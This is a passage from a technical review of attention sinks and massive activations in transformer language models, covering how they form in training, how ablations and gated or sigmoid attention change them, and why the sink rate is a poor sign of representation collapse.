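If a strong sink can accompany either healthy or degenerate token vectors, its value as a warning depends on how often it appears in models with no known fault, and it appears in nearly all of them. Gu and colleagues measured the sink rate, averaged over all layers, in openly released models given ordinary text, tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary, or a single repeated token.

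| Model | Ordinary text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 77.0% | 70.3% | 62.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 97.5% | 75.2% | 0% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 92.5% | 90.1% | 0% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 99.0% | 91.2% | 0% |

Sinks remain common on meaningless input, which fits Xiao and colleagues' earlier finding that a sink token's position matters far more than its meaning. The zeros occur because Mistral and the LLaMA models represent position only through the distance between a query and a key. When all tokens are the same, each position averages identical value vectors, so every position ends up with the same vector, massive activations included, and none stands out as a target for attention. GPT2-XL adds a different learned vector at each position, which keeps the tokens distinct.

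On repeated input, the token vectors in LLaMA3-8B are identical, which is literal rank collapse, and the sink rate is zero. The input causes this collapse, and the model is fine. The example shows that more collapse does not always mean more sink.

Instruction tuning, the further training that turns a base model into a chatbot, usually has little effect on the sink rate. In three of the four pairs that Gu and colleagues compared, the chat model's rate was within one percentage point of the base model's. In the fourth, Mistral-7B, the rate fell from 97.5% to 88.3%. The subject matter of the text also had a negligible effect across 17 domains, although individual prompts can differ.

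Sinks occur even in Pythia-14M, which has only 14 million parameters, but it is less clear whether they grow stronger with size. Barbero and colleagues' theory predicts that they do, and their measurements agreed with its predictions about model size and text length. However, Gu and colleagues compared five model families and found a tendency to increase with size only in Pythia. In Llama 3.1 405B, Barbero and colleagues found that about 80% of attention heads form strong sinks and that, on a typical prompt, almost 80% of all attention goes to the beginning-of-sequence token, a special marker placed before the text. The figure for heads counts only strong sinks, so it is not comparable with the 99% for LLaMA3-8B in the table.

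A head that attends to the first token most of the time may still be useful. Barbero and colleagues examined a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token when it is an apostrophe, and to the beginning-of-sequence token otherwise. In their example, the apostrophe's value vector has the largest norm and the beginning-of-sequence token's has the smallest, so the head writes a large update after an apostrophe and almost nothing elsewhere. On text with few apostrophes, this head would count towards the sink rate.

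### When sinks appear during training

Gu and colleagues also trained small models from scratch to find out when sinks form. Each model had ten layers and about 60 million parameters, not counting the embedding tables, and was trained on a sample of 5 billion tokens over 20,000 steps. Sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000, after one to two billion tokens, and became more pronounced as training went on. With a smaller learning rate, they appeared later and stayed weaker, even with extra steps to compensate. With much less text, repeated to fill the same number of steps, they disappeared. Those models also overfitted, but a further comparison suggested that overfitting was not the reason. In these runs, at least, sinks were a by-product of successful training.

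Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found similar timing in Pythia 410M, whose developers published checkpoints from step 1 to step 143,000. Around step 1,000, the norm of the first token's vector rose sharply, the entropy of the middle layers fell and the sink rate rose. The three remained coupled for the rest of training. Pythia's batches hold about two million tokens, so the change came after roughly two billion tokens, less than 1% of the way through the run. Almost every checkpoint a developer would consider releasing therefore comes after the transition.

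The final level of attention concentration differs between working models. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) tracked sink heads through the training of three 1B-class models (Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B). OLMo, trained on a collection of web text called DCLM, had a sharper transition and a higher final level than Pythia, trained on the Pile. The paper attributes this to the data, though Pythia and OLMo also differ in other design details. Whatever the cause, an alarm threshold fitted to one would be wrong for the other.

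### Norm, compression and sinks by layer

To compare the three signals in trained models, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues ran six models, from Pythia 410M to LLaMA3 8B, on the 7,500 training problems of GSM8K, a school mathematics dataset. They also looked at larger models, up to 120 billion parameters. In each of the six, the first token's norm jumps by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, usually somewhere in layers 0 to 5. At the same depth, entropy falls below 0.5 bits and the sink rate climbs towards 100%. Within a given model, this happens at the same layer for every input, such as layer 5 in Pythia 410M, although the strength of the sinks in later layers still depends on the prompt.

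The change in the first token's norm correlates with entropy at −0.9 (with a spread of 0.18 across models), and the norm correlates with the sink rate at 0.58 (with a spread of 0.25). The first correlation is less informative than it seems, because the theorem in the previous section shows that a matrix with one very long row must have low entropy. The theorem does not guarantee the second correlation. The norm accounts for about a third of the variation in the sink rate, so an auditor who measured only the norm would estimate the sink rate poorly. Both correlations come only from working models, so they cannot show how the signals would behave in a failed model.

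Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues propose that models process text in three phases. In roughly the first 20% of the layers, attention is broad and tokens exchange information. From there to about 85% of the depth, the first token has massive activations, most heads attend to it, and tokens nearly stop exchanging information. In the last layers, token norms become more similar and attention shifts to nearby tokens. The boundaries vary between models, and in some the first phase lasts only one layer.

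The recovery in the last layers is evidence against collapse. If the ordinary tokens had become identical in the middle of the network, every later layer would receive the same vector at each position, and a model like LLaMA would have to predict the same next word everywhere in the text, which working models do not do. This argument excludes only exact collapse, since small differences between tokens could survive the middle layers and grow later.

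### A circuit that recognises position zero

Many models begin every input with the same special token and could learn to treat that token as the sink, but others have no such token and attend to whatever word comes first. Peng, Li and colleagues (*How Attention Sinks Emerge in Large Language Models*, 2026) worked out how a network can find the first position, position zero, without relying on the meaning of the word there.

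The circuit depends on the mask that hides later tokens. In the first layer, many heads spread their attention evenly over everything they can see. The token at position zero can see only itself, so its attention output is a single value vector, while later tokens receive an average over several. Averaging shortens vectors that point in different directions. To calculate by how much, Peng and colleagues assume that every value vector has length one and lies on a cone around a common direction $u$:

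$$v_j = \gamma u + \sqrt{1-\gamma^2}\; s_j,$$

where the $s_j$ are random unit vectors perpendicular to $u$. If a token gives weight $p_j$ to token $j$, the expected squared length of its attention output $c$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|c\|^2 = \gamma^2 + (1-\gamma^2)\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_j p_j^2\Big].$$

At position zero, the sum of squared attention weights is 1, and so is the output's length. A token that spreads its attention evenly over 65 positions has a sum of 1/65 and, with $\gamma^2 = 0.5$, an output length of about 0.71. Llama-3.1-8B shows the same trend without its beginning-of-sequence token. The average length of its first layer's attention output is 0.87 at position zero, 0.82 at position one, 0.66 at position eight and 0.59 at position 64.

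The difference is modest but consistent enough for a feed-forward layer to detect. The layer's first part separates position zero from the rest, its activation function works as a gate, and its second part writes a vector in a fixed direction. By the end of the second block in Llama-3.1-8B, the first token's vector has a large norm and points almost the same way whatever word the token represents, and later heads attend to it.

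No single head makes position zero distinct. When Peng and colleagues removed heads from the first layer one at a time, it remained just as distinct or became more so. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* also supports the general idea, because changing the variance of chosen token representations was enough to create sinks at arbitrary positions. The circuit is probably not universal, since GPT-2's layers can identify the first token directly from its learned position vector.

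The circuit also explains some of the variation between models. In the three models of *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, the first two layers had no sink heads at any point in training, whereas Llama-3.1-8B has a sink in its second layer when the beginning-of-sequence token is present. Without that token, the early sink disappears and a new sink forms from the next layer on. In Qwen3-4B, which never had such a token, the sink appears after layer 2 and becomes pronounced after layer 7. A model's sink rate is averaged over its layers, so a model whose sink starts later will score lower for that reason alone.

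### The sink during one long training run

Peng and colleagues then tracked the sink through the training of a mixture-of-experts model, which has 30 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion for any one token. A sink formed at position zero in the middle layers within the first 15 billion training tokens. It began to fade at around 230 billion tokens, and attention from layer 2 onwards spread over the first several tokens of the input. This broader pattern lasted until at least 460 billion tokens. The sink then concentrated briefly on position one before returning to position zero, now in the shallow layers, where it stayed.

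They suggest that the stage a model has reached could indicate how far its pre-training has converged. If the sink has not yet settled into the shallow layers, more pre-training might improve the model before fine-tuning. They add that a later stage does not necessarily mean better performance.

The suggestion rests on one training run, and other models may not pass through the same stages. Even if it holds generally, it would help an auditor recognise undertraining, which is a different fault from collapsed representations. Monitoring the sink rate for the first token alone could also have raised a false alarm in this run, because the rate would have dropped when attention spread to neighbouring tokens and again when the sink moved to position one.

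### A nearly constant vector that acts as a bias

In a left-to-right model, the first token's vector depends on nothing but the first token, because every later token is hidden from it. Once a feed-forward layer adds a very large fixed vector, even that dependence nearly disappears. Write the first token's vector as $h = m + e$, where $m$ is the large part common to all inputs and $e$ is the part that depends on the word. Each sublayer reads $h$ only after normalisation, which (up to a constant factor and learned scales) divides it by its length:

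$$\frac{h}{\|h\|} \approx \frac{m}{\|m\|} + \frac{e_\perp}{\|m\|},$$

where $e_\perp$ is the part of $e$ perpendicular to $m$. If $m$ has length 1,000 and $e_\perp$ length 10, the word changes the normalised vector by only 1%. Peng and colleagues use the same approximation to explain why the vector stays stable during training: a weight update that shifts it slightly has little effect on its direction.

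A constant vector produces a constant key $k^*$ in each head. The score that token $i$ gives to the first token is then $q_i \cdot k^* / \sqrt{d_h}$, where only the query changes with the text, so the key works as a learned bias would. Gu and colleagues found that the first token's key in LLaMA3-8B is shorter than other keys but gets a high score because it points in nearly the same direction as most queries.

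Gu and colleagues tested the idea by giving each head of a small model an explicit bias, in the form of an extra learned key that is the same for every input and has a value vector fixed at zero. About 73% of heads then used the extra key as their sink, and the sink rate of the first token fell from 18.2% to zero. Validation loss was 3.72, against 3.73 for the standard model, and the massive activations disappeared. When they replaced the zero value vector with fixed vectors of increasing norm, the sink moved back to the first token, while the loss again hardly changed. The heads evidently use a fixed key that adds little to the output, and the first token normally provides it.

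This makes the low variance of the first token's vector easier to interpret. A bias is supposed to be the same for every input, so its low variance does not show how well the vectors of the other tokens preserve their differences.

### Rank during ordinary training

Statistics computed over many inputs also change considerably in healthy runs. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) tracks RankMe through the published checkpoints of OLMo and Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, and describes three phases. Rank falls quickly in an initial warm-up phase, then rises substantially over a period that coincides with the peak in memorisation of short word sequences. In the third phase, variance concentrates in the leading directions again while the others contract, and performance on downstream tasks improves markedly.

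An alarm triggered by any fall in rank would therefore go off twice in a normal run, the second time while the model was becoming more capable. Because rank falls, rises and falls again, a model that has barely started to learn could have the same RankMe as one that is nearly finished, and an auditor with a single checkpoint might not be able to tell which it was from RankMe alone. Later training also changes RankMe. The paper reports that supervised fine-tuning and preference training expand the geometry, while reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers compresses it.

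The Pythia results here and in the work of Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues do not contradict each other, because they describe two kinds of variation that can change independently. In Pythia 410M, the middle layers compress early and stay compressed, which describes the tokens within one input, including the very long first vector. Rank in the Pythia models goes on to rise and then fall, which describes variation over many inputs.

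### Embeddings from compressed layers

Embedding tasks use a language model to turn a whole text into one vector, which another program uses to classify the text or find similar ones. They are a useful check on the compression valley because they depend on the vectors of different texts staying distinguishable. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues report that performance on these tasks peaks in the compressed middle layers. Text generation needs the model's full depth, and most of its improvement begins only in the latter half of the compressed phase.

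Treating the first token separately largely resolves the apparent paradox. Suppose an embedding is the average of 100 token vectors. The first has length 1,000 and is the same for every text, so it contributes a constant vector of length 10 to the average. The other 99 tokens together contribute a vector of length 5 that depends on the text and is perpendicular to the constant. If two texts have text-dependent vectors that are perpendicular to each other, the cosine similarity of their embeddings is $100/125 = 0.8$. Without the first token, it would be zero. A linear classifier can cancel the constant with its intercept and still use all the remaining differences between texts.

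If a compressed layer's embeddings perform well on these tasks, the layer has kept the distinctions the tasks depend on, such as topic or overall meaning. It may still have lost finer detail about individual words, since a text's topic could survive that loss. But good embeddings are strong evidence against dimensional collapse across inputs, which would have damaged them first.

### A diagnosis of representation collapse

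*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats the same phenomena as a defect and traces massive activations to one layer in each model, called the Massive Emergence Layer. In Qwen3-4B this is layer 7, which matches the depth where Peng and colleagues saw the sink become pronounced. Unusually large normalisation weights in this layer single out the first token, and the feed-forward network then enlarges its representation to hundreds of times its earlier size. Shi and colleagues conclude that representations collapse into a low-dimensional subspace at this point and that attention sinks result from this collapse.

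Three measurements of the first token support the diagnosis. The norm of its vector stays nearly level through the middle layers after layer 7, its activation pattern barely changes from layer to layer, and its cosine similarity between different inputs is almost constant. These results convincingly describe the first token, especially since Qwen3-4B has no beginning-of-sequence token that could trivially explain the uniformity. Across many inputs, the vectors at this one position point in nearly the same direction.

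But all three measurements concern only the first token. They don't measure how many directions the other tokens' vectors occupy, though those vectors carry nearly everything the model has computed about the text. The first token's vector also has little information to lose, since it could never encode more than the identity of the first word, and later tokens can copy that in the six layers before the vector becomes large. To show that the model's representations collapse, one would need to measure the effective rank of the remaining tokens' vectors before and after layer 7.

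The attention a token receives depends on the query as well as the token's key. Shi and colleagues leave out the query in their further argument that a fixed direction makes attention rigid, because a key that never changes produces similar attention patterns for every input. Suppose a head has nine other tokens, each with a score of zero. The first token receives 86% of the attention if its score with the current query is 4, and 4% if the score is −1, though its key is the same in both cases. The apostrophe head in Gemma 7B switches in this way.

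Their best evidence for harm comes from a method that masks selected coordinates of the first token's vector, setting them to zero before attention. Masking a tenth of the coordinates raised a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B's average score on five tests of knowledge and reasoning from 64.4 to 64.9, while masking all of them lowered it to 37.9. Masking also improved some results in mathematics and on a test of needless refusals. The default first-token vector may well be slightly worse than it could be, but the cause is uncertain. The mask also weakens the sink, and zeroing the same coordinates of a nearly constant vector can leave another nearly constant vector, so the better scores do not show that a lack of diversity was the problem.

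### Sink rate and validation loss

Gu and colleagues trained their small models on the same data and changed one part of the setup at a time, so sink rate and quality can be compared directly. Small amounts of weight decay, a penalty on large weights, did no harm, but large amounts severely damaged the model. One method of encoding position made the model hard to train.

| Setup | Sink rate of first token | Validation loss |
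|---|---|---|
| Standard (weight decay 0.1, rotary positions) | 18.2% | 3.73 |
| Weight decay 0.5 | 41.1% | 3.80 |
| Weight decay 2.0 | 6.1% | 4.23 |
| Weight decay 5.0 | 0.01% | 5.24 |
| Absolute positions | 32.7% | 3.74 |
| Relative positions | 35.5% | 5.45 |
| Extra learned key in each head | 0% | 3.72 |

The models with absolute and relative positions have almost the same sink rate, but their losses correspond to perplexities of about 42 and 233. The model with an extra key and the one with extreme weight decay both have sink rates of practically zero, but the first is as good as any in the table and the second has hardly learned to predict text. No threshold on the sink rate separates the good models from the bad ones, so the sink rate alone cannot serve as a measure of quality. These models are tiny by current standards, and the damage came from unsuitable training settings, so the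 table does not show how sinks behave when a large model degenerates for other reasons.

Even if collapse always came with attention sinks, a high sink rate would be a poor indicator of degeneration, because sinks are so common in healthy models. Suppose that 95% of healthy models and all degenerate models exceed some threshold. A reading above the threshold then multiplies the odds of degeneration by $1/0.95$, or about 1.05, so odds of 1 to 99 become about 1.05 to 99. A conventional model with a high rate has probably trained past its first few thousand steps. An unexpectedly low rate is more worth investigating, but an auditor would first have to rule out an architecture that lets heads place attention weight somewhere other than a sink token.

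## Interventions: what happens when the concentration is removed

Removing the sink from a trained model can raise its perplexity several hundredfold. But a model trained from the start with a suitable substitute for the sink can have almost no sink and still predict text about as well as a conventional one. Both models would show the same low sink rate, so an auditor could not tell them apart by that rate alone.

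### Initial tokens removed from the cache

Llama-2-13B's collapse when its first four tokens left the cache was an extreme case. Xiao and colleagues ran the same test on other released models and on two small models they trained themselves, one with a learned placeholder token at the start of every training text. The table gives perplexity by the number of initial tokens in the cache. Cache sizes and texts differ between rows, so only values within a row are comparable.

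| Model | None | One | Four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 17.90 | 12.12 | 12.12 |
| Pythia-12B | 21.62 | 11.95 | 12.09 |
| MPT-7B | 460.29 | 14.99 | 14.99 |
| Llama-2-7B | 3,359.95 | 11.88 | 9.59 |
| 160M, standard | 27.87 | 18.49 | 18.05 |
| 160M, learned placeholder | 1,235 | 18.01 | 18.02 |

The softmax formula explains much of the damage. If the sink takes a share $a$ of an attention row and is then removed, every remaining weight grows by a factor of $1/(1-a)$. A head with $a = 0.8$ and a near-zero sink value then writes an update about five times as large. The factor is 20 for $a = 0.95$ but only 1.25 for $a = 0.2$, so both the overall scale and the balance between heads change, and later layers receive inputs unlike those they received in training.

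Losing the earlier text itself has little effect on perplexity. Xiao and colleagues also discarded everything except the recent tokens and recomputed all keys and values from those tokens alone. This is slow, but perplexity stayed nearly as low as with the initial tokens in the cache. After recomputation, the oldest remaining token can attend only to itself, so it can become a new sink.

Of the two small models, the one with the placeholder as a dedicated sink needs only that token, but losing it does far more harm than losing the opening tokens does to the standard model. Gu and colleagues similarly report a significant drop in performance when they remove learned attention biases from models trained with them. In each case, the size of the damage reflects how much the model had come to depend on the removed component, not how good the model was beforehand.

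### The feed-forward update in Llama 3 8B

Removing tokens from the cache takes away the sink but leaves open where it came from. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues intervened earlier, at the layer where the first token's vector becomes very long. They kept the attention update to that token and deleted the feed-forward update:

$$x_1^{(\ell+1)} = x_1^{(\ell)} + \text{Attn}^{(\ell)}(x_1).$$

In Llama 3 8B, the first token's norm is normally about 100 times as large as the other tokens' norms. Deleting this one update in the first layer kept it within a factor of two of them. The sink rate fell from 0.85–1.0 to zero. Entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02, and this result is consistent with the theorem about one very long row.

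The size of this recovery is hard to judge because Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues state the values in bits, but the captions of their main plots call the quantity normalised entropy, which usually means a fraction of the maximum. An entropy of half a bit would mean that the strongest direction still holds at least 89% of the total squared length, so most of the compression would remain, whereas half the maximum would mean that the tokens are much more diverse. Sink rate, entropy and norm are all internal statistics, so the ablation shows that one causes another in this model, but not whether the altered model still writes well.

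Results were similar in other models, but Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B build their massive activations in several stages, and deleting one stage only partly reduces the compression. Deleting all the stages removes it, but in Pythia 410M the sinks remain. A low-entropy matrix and a high sink rate therefore need not have the same cause, and an auditor cannot infer one from the other.

### Several ways to build a sink

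Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, studied the smallest GPT-2 in more detail. They ran it on 300 inputs of 40 tokens each, drawn from film reviews, mathematics problems and code, and measured the average attention from tokens in the second half of an input to the first position. This average was 0.563 without any intervention.

When Ran-Milo and colleagues replaced GPT-2's learned vector for the first position with the one for the second, attention to the first position fell to 0.017. Zeroing the first token's word embedding instead left it at 0.561. GPT-2 also adds a learned bias to every query, and setting these biases to zero reduced the attention to 0.251. Removing the three columns of the key matrix that act on the massive activations reduced it only to 0.367, and removing three random columns had no measurable effect.

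Many other architectures lack query biases or learned position vectors and still have sinks. Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that no part of GPT-2's circuit is necessary for sinks in general, although GPT-2 itself depends on every part. This makes the exception in Pythia 410M less surprising. It also means that an ablation can identify the parts one trained model uses to produce a sink, but not the parts every model needs.

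In one of their interventions, they exchanged the processed position signals of the first two tokens. Attention to the first position fell to 0.035 because the sink moved with the signal. A monitor that measured only the first token would have wrongly recorded a near-total loss of the sink.

### Masking the first token in Qwen3-4B

Removing the concentration completely and weakening it slightly can have opposite effects. Shi and colleagues masked coordinates of the first token in every layer from the one where massive activations appear onward. They started with the coordinates that had the largest learned weights in the normalisation step before attention. They applied the mask to a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B without further training, and separately fine-tuned the model with the mask in place. The scores are percentages.

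| Test | No mask | 70% masked afterwards | All masked afterwards | All masked during fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 53.77 | 54.17 | 27.72 | 52.40 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 80.30 | 81.01 | 49.44 | 77.20 |
| ARC-C (science questions) | 86.69 | 86.25 | 29.66 | 85.07 |
| MathQA | 37.25 | 37.49 | 20.87 | 34.47 |
| StrategyQA | 64.15 | 64.22 | 61.75 | 62.05 |

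Masking every coordinate leaves the model close to guessing on the first four tests, which are multiple choice. Yet masking as much as 70% of the coordinates does almost no harm, so the vector is evidently quite redundant. The choice of coordinates matters, though. Performance fell substantially when Shi and colleagues masked random coordinates or those with the largest activations.

As the last column shows, fine-tuning with the whole vector masked recovers most of the performance lost when the same mask is applied without fine-tuning. If the projections have no bias terms, an all-zero vector has a key and a value of zero, so the first token always gets an attention score of zero and contributes nothing to the output. The model can largely adjust to such a token with a short period of training.

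Shi and colleagues conclude that removing the sink entirely always hurts and that moderate weakening helps, but their results in mathematics are less uniform. On GSM8K, a separately fine-tuned model scored 20.3% without a mask, 22.0% with a tenth of the coordinates masked, and 20.9% with all of them masked. On AIME competition problems, masking 30% raised the score from 5.9% to 7.6%, but the standard deviations across three runs were above two points. On XSTest, which tests for needless refusals, the full mask raised the score from 66.2% to 79.8%, the best result in its group. The same intervention reduced a sister model's scores on knowledge tests to chance level, so a single behavioural test can also miss severe damage.

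The first token matters far more than any single head that attends to it. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026), which examines models that combine text with sound and images, reports that disabling the sink's characteristic coordinates at one sink token reduced all four scores on an audio-visual benchmark to zero. Disabling them at a randomly chosen visual sink token left performance close to normal. By contrast, *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing any one head with a high sink score barely changed MMLU accuracy in three models.

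### Attention weights that need not sum to one

The models above all grew up with softmax. Gu and colleagues trained others with sigmoid attention, which scores each token independently:

$$w_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s_{ij}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} w_{ij} v_j.$$

If 100 tokens all have a score of −8, their weights add up to only 0.03, so the head outputs almost nothing, and no token has to absorb the other 0.97. To compute a sink rate for such a model, Gu and colleagues divided each weight by the sum of its row, but only for the measurement.

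| Size and attention | Sink rate | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| 60M, softmax | 18.18% | 3.73 |
| 60M, sigmoid, normalised | 30.24% | 3.74 |
| 60M, sigmoid, not normalised | 0.44% | 3.70 |
| 1B, softmax | 45.11% | 3.07 |
| 1B, sigmoid, not normalised | 2.46% | 3.10 |

Forcing the sigmoid weights to sum to one brings the sink back, so the constraint matters more than the choice of function. The massive activations also disappear in the sigmoid models without normalisation. The small sigmoid model has slightly lower loss than its softmax counterpart, and the larger one has slightly higher loss. A loss difference of 0.03 corresponds to about 3% in perplexity, so the experiment leaves open whether sigmoid attention worsens performance at larger sizes. The results still show that a model with almost no sink can be far from degenerate.

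*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) studies a task in which the model must act only when a trigger token appears. It proves that a single-layer softmax model with low loss must attend strongly to a sink at every position without the trigger. A model with ReLU attention, whose weights can be exactly zero, reached comparable accuracy with almost no attention on the first token.

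### Learned sink terms in released models

Some developers keep softmax and give each head a learned number $b$ that competes with the real tokens. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models do this, as does MiMo-V2-Flash, according to *Attention Sink in Transformers*. The weight of token $t$ becomes

$$\tilde{A}_t = \frac{e^{s_t}}{e^b + \sum_m e^{s_m}}.$$

According to *Heads of Security* (2026), GPT-OSS discards the share of attention that goes to $b$ and does not rescale the remaining weights, so each row's weights on real tokens can sum to much less than one.

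This term acts as a gate on the head's output. Write $Z = \sum_m e^{s_m}$ for the ordinary denominator and $A_t = e^{s_t}/Z$ for the ordinary weight. Then

$$\tilde{A}_t = A_t \cdot \frac{Z}{Z + e^b} = A_t \cdot \sigma(\ln Z - b),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves this equivalence. Take $b = 3$ and 20 tokens with scores of zero. Then $Z = 20$, and the head writes half of what it would without the term. If one of the tokens has a score of 6 instead, $Z$ rises to 422 and the head writes 95%. The relative weights of the real tokens never change.

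A built-in sink does not always replace the first token. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) tested a GPT-OSS-style term, which absorbed most of the surplus attention in some heads, but in others the first token remained the main sink. The term did not consistently improve perplexity on downstream tasks, and the final design omits it. Gu and colleagues had found that in their small models an extra learned key took over from the first token almost completely. One reason for the difference may be that their key's score depends on the query, while the GPT-OSS-style term $b$ is the same for every query.

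These terms also make the sink rate ambiguous. Suppose that $b$ takes 75% of a row, the first token 10% and all other tokens 15%. The first token's weight of 0.10 is well below the usual sink threshold of 0.3, but rescaling the real tokens' weights to sum to one raises it to 0.40, which counts as a sink. Both figures are correct, but they are not comparable, and an auditor cannot tell from either one that the head is mostly switched off without also recording the discarded share.

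### Gated attention

A gate can also be explicit. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiplied each head's output by numbers between zero and one:

$$Y' = Y \odot \sigma(XW_\theta).$$

Here $Y$ is the output of attention, $X$ the token's own normalised vector, $W_\theta$ a learned matrix and $\odot$ multiplication coordinate by coordinate. A head whose gate is near zero can now attend evenly to every token and still output almost nothing. The average share of attention on the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and in one layer from 83% to 4%.

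The gated models performed slightly better than those without gates. In a mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion parameters (2.54 billion active per token), gating lowered perplexity after 400 billion training tokens from 6.026 to 5.761 and raised MMLU accuracy from 58.8% to 60.8%. Adding 400 million parameters' worth of experts instead only lowered perplexity to 5.964, so extra parameters alone don't explain the improvement. A gate with a single number per head added just 1.6 million parameters and lowered perplexity to 5.792. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, with total parameters held equal, perplexity fell less, from 6.180 to 6.130.

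Gating also made training more stable. At a high learning rate, a 48-layer model of the standard design ended with a perplexity of 9.195, and its gated counterpart with 7.325. In a longer run, the standard model diverged, while the gated one reached 7.078. Qiu and colleagues attribute the gains to the gate's extra non-linearity and its sparsity (most gate values are close to zero), so the missing sink should not get all the credit. The results do show that a model of this size can train well without a strong first-token sink.

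### Sinks and massive activations one at a time

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) shows that sinks and massive activations do not always occur together, although gates and sigmoid attention suppress both. The researchers trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, changed one part of the design at a time, and measured perplexity, sink rate and the largest activation.

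| Variant | Sink rate | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 46.0% | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 44.7% | 520 | 9.8 |
| Bounded function in place of normalisation | 61.0% | 153 | 10.0 |
| One gate per head | 6.4% | 186 | 10.1 |
| Training loss only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 13.0% | 38,470 | 10.1 |

The extra normalisation limits how much any block can add to the residual stream, so very large values build up less easily. The bounded function, DynamicTanh, squashes each coordinate separately. With either change the first token remains a sink, but the model makes it stand out in another way. In the last row, Sun, Canziani and colleagues ignored the model's errors on early positions, so it was never trained to predict from a short context. Its sinks mostly disappeared, while its largest activation became ten times as large. They infer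 that sinks mainly help heads focus on nearby words and ignore distant ones when those are not useful.

Strong and weak sinks each occur with and without massive activations, at nearly the same perplexity. A compression valley that comes from one very long vector should therefore be much shallower in the variants with small activations, even though they predict about as well. This is consistent with the ablation in Llama 3 8B, where removing the massive activation removed the sinks because the model had already learned to build them from it. A model trained under other constraints can learn to form sinks without a massive activation.

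The gate can replace a sink only if it depends on the current text. Gates with fixed learned values left the sink rate at 41% to 44%, and gates computed only from a token's position left it at 41%. This supports the view that a sink lets a head switch off for some inputs and not others.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues also varied the training settings without changing the architecture, and in these runs a low sink rate usually accompanied worse training. With a quarter of the standard learning rate, the sink rate was 18.6% and perplexity was 11.8. With twice the training data, the sink rate was 63.3% and perplexity was 9.5. They call the sink rate a robust proxy for the health of optimisation, but one of their runs weakens this claim. When the learning rate stayed constant instead of decaying, the sink rate rose from 46.0% to 56.8% although perplexity worsened from 10.1 to 10.7. The proxy may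 still be useful for rough comparisons between runs of one design, but it fails across designs, since the gated model would look the least healthy of all.

### Sinks that carry information

Sinks may do more than switch heads off, and equal perplexity does not rule this out. Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features*, propose that some sinks label groups of tokens, in a process they call "catch, tag, and release". A sink catches the attention of a set of tokens, and the head copies the sink's value vector to all of them as a common tag. The tokens then carry the tag through the residual stream to later layers, which can use it to tell the groups apart.

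They prove that a two-layer network can solve a small task this way. Given a list of numbers with a separator somewhere in it, the network must average the numbers after the separator. For 5, 9, separator, 2, 4, the answer is 3. In the first layer, every number after the separator attends to it and receives a large value in a spare coordinate. In the second layer, the last token attends only to tokens with that value, so it averages 2 and 4. The separator is an attention sink, but its value vector is far from zero.

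Zhang and colleagues looked for evidence in a real model, Phi-3 Medium. In one head of an early layer, two tokens acted as sinks, and the outputs of the other tokens clustered according to which sink they attended to. A similar grouping was visible in layer 17. Zhang and colleagues then compressed the model by half with three pruning methods. OATS, which keeps a low-rank part of each weight matrix, preserved the sinks, while Wanda and SparseGPT lost some of them. All three versions had similar accuracy on MMLU without worked examples in the prompt. As the number of examples rose to five, the OATS version became more accurate than the other two, and the SparseGPT version did not improve.

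The pruning experiment is suggestive, but the three methods differ in more than their treatment of sinks. OATS may preserve other useful structure in the low-rank part. Models in general don't need sinks to learn from examples, since Qiu and colleagues' gated models did well on few-shot benchmarks. Both results fit a narrower reading, in which a model that has learned to separate examples with sinks may lose that ability when compression destroys the sinks, while a model with gates can learn to separate examples another way.

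Zhang and colleagues apply their account mainly to later sinks and accept that the first token acts as a bias or an off switch. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites recent work suggesting that sinks can carry global information and shape a model's output. In a left-to-right model, the first token can attend only to itself, so any such information would have to come from later sinks.

Tags also make activation geometry harder to interpret. Like the output of a broadcast sink, a tag with a large norm makes all the tokens that receive it nearly parallel. With two groups and two perpendicular tags, most of the representations' squared norm lies along two directions. The representations have partly collapsed by several of the usual statistics, but they keep all their earlier information and also record each token's group.

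### What a low or falling sink rate may indicate

An undamaged model can have a low sink rate because it uses a gate, a sigmoid or a learned sink term. A training objective that leaves out short contexts can also lower the rate, and this would not be visible in the model's code. A gated model can contain heads that write almost nothing yet show no sink, so a low rate does not prove that all its heads are in use.

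The sudden loss of an existing sink may be more serious. If the sink rate falls from 90% to 10% between nearby checkpoints with the same architecture, later layers may be receiving updates on a scale they have not learned to handle, as happens when the initial tokens leave the cache. The fall could also be harmless, because the sink may have moved to the next token, as in GPT-2, or training may have reorganised it gradually, as in the mixture-of-experts run that Peng and colleagues followed. Measuring attention to every position would show whether the sink had moved, and held-out loss would show whether the change did any damage.

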